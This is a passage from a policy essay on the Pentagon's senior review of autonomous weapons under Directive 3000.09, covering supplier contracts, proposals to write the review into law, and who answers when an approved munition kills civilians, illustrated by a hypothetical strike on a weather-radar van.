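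If the Army had wanted Claude to choose targets for a munition, the senior review could in principle have settled the argument about Claude's reliability. But a supplier has no right to see the review's evidence or learn its outcome, so it would have to trust a procedure that the department can waive or rewrite.

The presidential memo of June 2026 further weakened suppliers' position. Companies may no longer withdraw a deployed model on their own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Officials must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memo's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A company with doubts therefore has most of its bargaining power before it signs a contract.

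### Citing the directive in a contract

A supplier could accept "any lawful use" and ask for a clause committing the department to follow Directive 3000.09, though the value of that clause would depend on its wording. The department does not appear to have published its agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI in full, so outsiders cannot tell how far those agreements rely on the directive.

If the contract referred to the directive "as amended", the department could change the supplier's protection by changing its own policy. It could drop the senior review and put the model in a weapon that no senior official had approved, without breaching the contract. A clause that named the January 2023 version would protect the supplier better, because later changes to the directive would not alter the standard in the contract.

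Even the 2023 version gives a supplier less protection than it might expect. A promise not to let AI direct weapons "where department policy requires human control" might rule out very little, because the directive requires human judgment, not control. To enforce the promise, the supplier would also have to find out about a breach, which is difficult if the weapon is secret. It might be able to sue, but that would be slow.

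### Law or internal policy?

The strongest argument for a law is that Trump would need Congress to repeal it, whereas he could order a rewrite of the directive by himself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate's draft, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm" and that current law was not keeping up with AI.

Congress would be the main outside enforcer of a law requiring the review. None of the three Senate bills expressly lets an outsider sue if officials skip the review, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess military decisions. Congress can already hold hearings and withhold money, so outside enforcement is a weaker argument for a law than it sounds. A law would still give legislators a fixed standard to enforce, and officials would find it harder to defend breaking a law than departing from their own policy.

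The case for leaving the review in a directive is that weapons change faster than Congress passes laws. If the HALO Act's rule on lost communications became law and proved too strict, the Army might have to wait years for an amendment. A law could also preserve weaknesses in the directive. Both the Coons-Reed bill and the HALO Act copy its loosely worded exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

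Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could codify some or all of the directive, keep a power to waive parts of it, and let detailed rules expire after a year or two unless legislators renew them. An expiry date would force Congress to revisit outdated rules. But renewal would probably depend on the annual defence act. The trouble over the 2027 act shows how a dispute about a war or voter identification could let the review lapse.

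A short law would avoid most of these problems. Congress could require the three signatures at each stage, put a time limit on waivers, and make the department give notice before it changes the directive. The department would still control the technical criteria and could revise them as weapons changed.

Congress could enforce such a law by refusing to fund any non-exempt autonomous weapon that lacks the required signatures. The Army would then need the first approval before it could fund formal development of its munition. Auditors would need access to the exemption records as well as the approvals to catch weapons wrongly classified as exempt.

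## Does approval by named officials make anyone answerable?

If a weapon kills the wrong people, someone can ask the few powerful officials who approved it in the senior review why they allowed it. But Directive 3000.09 does not require them to give reasons, and it sets no penalty for a careless approval.

Being answerable means having to explain a decision and facing consequences if the explanation is poor. The argument that named approval achieves this has five premises:

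1. Identifiable people decide whether to allow the weapon.
2. The weapon cannot go ahead without them.
3. They know enough to judge it.
4. A record shows what they decided and why.
5. Someone can hold them to it.

If all five are true, a person is answerable for the authority the department has given a machine. The directive's text supports the first two fairly well, the third only in part, and the last two poorly.

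### Testing the premises

The directive identifies approvers by their posts, which is enough to establish who held a post on the day of an approval. It does not make clear whether an approver may let a deputy sign. The White House's June 2026 memorandum is stricter about a lesser matter. If an agency makes an exception to keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly breached the memorandum's policies, the head of the agency must report the exception in writing "without designee". The directive has no such wording, so an under secretary might be able to blame a deputy for an approval.

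The directive clearly bars a weapon that needs the review from going ahead without the officials' approval, but nobody in particular has to sign the finding that a weapon is exempt. A waiver moves the decision to one person, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. This arguably makes it easier to know whom to blame, although the Deputy Secretary does not have to check any of the criteria before granting it.

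The officials' knowledge is harder to assess. They must "verify" each criterion, so by giving approval they claim that each one has been met. Investigators could easily check some of these claims later, such as whether lawyers had completed their review. But an official can nearly always say that the level of human judgment seemed appropriate at the time. According to Just Security, US diplomats at the United Nations described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague. Small Wars Journal (2026) quoted one explanation, that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

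People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can control or predict it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot predict everything it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot take the blame either. He called this a responsibility gap. The gap is widest for a weapon that keeps learning after approval, but a weapon with fixed software can also surprise its reviewers, because tests can't rule out rare mistakes.

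One reply is that people can answer for a risk even if they cannot predict the accident. A company that sells cars whose brakes fail on one trip in 1,000 doesn't know which driver will crash, but it is still to blame for selling them. The reviewers could likewise answer for accepting a munition that might attack the wrong target on 1% of flights. This reply seems largely right, but it is hard to apply unless the reviewers write down how much risk they accepted, and the directive doesn't require them to.

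The lack of written reasons also weakens the premise about records. The department's AI principles call for auditable methods, data sources and design documents, which would help investigators reconstruct what the engineers did, but they do not cover the reasoning of the officials who approved the weapon. The department would presumably keep a signed approval, but a signature alone does not show whether an official knew about a fault and accepted it, which might be a defensible judgement, or never read about it, which would be negligence.

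The president could hold the approvers accountable by dismissing them, and Congress could do so by questioning them. The administration relies mainly on the chain of command for accountability, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". But the operational chain of command runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders. It does not include the under secretaries, and by law the Vice Chairman may not command any forces. Even a strict rule that commanders must answer for their attacks might therefore not apply to the approvers.

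The June memorandum's paragraph on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answer for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention mistaken attacks. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### Approving a weapon and ordering an attack

The approvers allow the Army to field a type of munition, and a commander decides, perhaps years later, to launch one in a particular attack. The directive gives the approvers and the commander different duties. Under paragraph 1.2.b, people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" a weapon must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war. The approvers authorise use in a loose sense, because fielding makes a weapon available for operations, but the phrase more naturally describes an officer who permits an attack.

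One of the directive's AI principles is broader. It requires personnel to remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", which should include the people who approve them. But the principle would not apply to a radar-hunting munition that used only traditional software.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill also focuses on the people nearest the attack. The Arms Control Association quotes the bill as requiring that systems let "commanders and operators" exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That would be a useful standard for designers, but it would not make the officials who approve the systems responsible for anything.

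Political promises blur the distinction between approving a weapon and ordering an attack. Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary described a similar understanding with China's president. Every weapon that passes the senior review is consistent with these promises if approving a type of weapon counts as the human decision. But if a human has to choose each target, using a munition that searches a valley by itself violates them, even if senior officials approved the weapon.

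In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's attack. He argued that it would be unfair to blame designers who had warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, or a commander who did not choose the target, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons was unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. He did not include the officials who approve a weapon for service among the candidates, and the senior review could be seen as an attempt to make them responsible.

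Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). A commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime. But if the weapon attacked civilians without anyone intending it, prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit the crime that the doctrine requires.

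Suing for compensation is difficult too. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, largely because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The state can therefore compensate victims without any individual answering for the deaths.

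The US government holds that people remain responsible. The department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) states that the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and avoiding excessive harm bind people, not weapons. A commander who launches an autonomous munition must still take precautions and cannot use the software's choice of target as an excuse. In 2019 the United States and other parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

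This reply is correct about commanders' duties, but it doesn't fully answer *Mind the Gap*, which also covers cases where nobody has committed a crime. If an engineer, a reviewer and a colonel are each slightly careless, all three may have failed in their duties without any court being able to convict them.

The same problem arises when people choose the targets. In August 2021 a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People had chosen the target after watching the car for hours. An Air Force investigation found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the department announced in December that it would punish nobody. A fair assessment would compare accountability for autonomous weapons with this record, rather than with an ideal in which every wrongful death leads to a trial.

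### A strike on a civilian vehicle

Suppose the three officials have approved the radar-hunting munition for fielding. A colonel orders an attack on mobile air defence radars in a 30-kilometre box, and a sergeant launches the munition. It dives into a van with a weather radar on its roof and kills three researchers.

Investigators find that nobody had tested the munition against a mobile weather radar. The munition's developer had disclosed this in an appendix to the test report. The colonel had relied on a four-day-old survey that showed no civilian transmitters in the box. The sergeant had followed the checklist and had no radio link to the munition after launch.

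| Who | What they decided | Likely defence | Who could demand an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | To field the munition despite the gap in testing | Their staff did not mention the appendix | The Secretary, the president and Congress |
| Colonel | To search the whole box on the basis of an old survey | Senior officials had approved the munition for such searches | Superior officers, investigators and military courts |
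| Sergeant | To launch as ordered | She could not see the van or stop the munition | Superior officers, investigators and military courts |
| Developer | To deliver the munition with a known gap in testing | It had told the Army | The department under the contract, and perhaps the courts |

The approvers should answer for making the munition available without dealing with the gap. They could have demanded more tests or banned its use near civilian roads. But the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who saw the test results, could point out that only the earlier review's list includes risk to non-targets. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had to check that risk before the results existed. Only the other two offices took part in both reviews.

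The colonel should answer for the size of the box and the age of the survey. Her defence shows how the approvers and the commander can each rely on the other to deal with a risk. The approvers expected commanders to choose areas without civilian transmitters, and she expected the approvers to have checked that the munition could recognise a weather radar. Written conditions on the approval would make it clearer who was responsible. Combatant commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, so if the approval had required a survey less than 24 hours old, she would clearly have broken that condition. If the approval had no conditions, more of the blame would belong to the approvers.

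The sergeant has the least to answer for but may be the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In two of her cases, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, accounts of the operators' mistakes drew attention away from how the systems had confused them.

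The directive could help or hurt the sergeant. The reviewers must check that trained operators can readily understand the controls, so a misleading display would be evidence against the approvers and the Army. But the Army must also certify that it has trained operators to exercise appropriate human judgment. After the accident, it could use that certification to argue that the weapon and the training were sound and that she made the mistake.

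The developer may have the best legal position. The directive applies to the Department of Defense's own organisations, so it does not bind companies directly. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can defeat a claim over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of dangers that it knew about but the government did not. The appendix would help show that the developer gave such a warning. Disclosing the dangers would move responsibility to the government, which is fair only if someone there with the power to act reads the appendix.

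### Three signatures and little time

Because all three officials must approve a weapon, any one of them can stop it, but each can also blame the other two after an accident. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result.

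Thompson thought officials should be judged by what they personally did and knew, rather than concluding that nobody is responsible or that only the person at the top is. By that standard, the approvers' responsibility is clearer than that of most officials, because a refusal by any one of them would have kept the munition out of service. Each of the three can be fully responsible, since blaming one does not reduce the blame on the others.

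Sharing the review can still make each official less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone would have a 50% chance of noticing the gap in testing. Three reviewers working independently and with the same care would all miss it only 12.5% of the time. But if each trusted the others to study the report, and so had only a 20% chance of noticing the gap, they would all miss it 51% of the time, about as often as one reviewer working alone.

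At present all three officials must verify every criterion, so no single official has to explain any particular one. The department could keep the three vetoes and also make a single official answerable for each criterion. For example, the Vice Chairman might have to explain the evidence on training, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment might have to explain the test results.

Senior officials have the authority to refuse a powerful military service's request, unlike a mid-level test engineer, but they have much less time to read test reports. If an under secretary spent two full days on each case, two cases a year would be easy to fit in, but 40 would take 80 working days. In practice, staff would do most of the reading, and the official who signed would mainly be vouching for their work.

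Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned in May that as spending on autonomous weapons grows, the department's "policy architecture really has to scale with it" (Army Times, *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, 2026). More staff would help reviewers with the reading, but the more people prepare a case, the harder it becomes to establish who overlooked part of it.

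### Who speaks for the people at risk?

Every approver works for the organisation that wants the weapon. The working group that supports them considers the department's interests. Those interests include obeying the law and keeping allies, so the group's members have reasons to care about civilian deaths, but none of them is assigned to represent the people who live near the targets. Senator Gallego's office said his questions about the planned update covered safeguards for civilians in countries that host US forces, but those civilians have no way to ask the reviewers directly.

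Autonomous weapons have official advocates. According to Vincent, the leaders of Project Agincourt, whose chief executive is Owen West, issued the memo setting deadlines for the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. Such advocates can explain to the approvers what troops would lose if a weapon were refused.

The department already accepts outsiders on the ethics boards that review research with human subjects. Federal rules that it has adopted require each board to have at least one member who is not otherwise affiliated with the institution. An autonomous weapon can put far more people at risk than most experiments, and those people have not consented. A retired judge or civilian-harm expert with a security clearance could join the working group and send the approvers a written opinion. The department would first have to change the directive's rules on membership.

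Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the approvers are more accountable than any outside expert. Voters elect the president, who nominates the under secretaries and the Vice Chairman and can remove them, and elected senators confirm them. An unelected outsider who blocked a weapon that troops needed would answer to nobody. Horowitz writes in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's article that experts from both parties have long wanted a human chain of accountability from the American people through the president to the troops.

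This is a good reason to leave the final decision with the approvers, but not to exclude an outside adviser. It also depends on voters and legislators learning about bad approvals, which is difficult while the department keeps the reviews secret. Human Rights Watch argues that the policy needs transparency to promote accountability. Even with full transparency, most of the civilians at risk could not vote in American elections because they live in other countries.

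The power to remove officials can also make them less cautious. Hegseth, the under secretaries' boss, wants the military to adopt autonomous weapons quickly. In February 2025 he replaced the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. An under secretary thinking of refusing to approve a weapon might well remember that. Horowitz warns that human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect "institutional checks and balances".

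Timing adds to the pressure to approve. Refusing the munition disappoints a superior immediately, but an official who approves it may have left office years before it hits the van, and by then the president cannot dismiss them. Congress could still call the former official to testify, and would learn much more if the approval came with written reasons.
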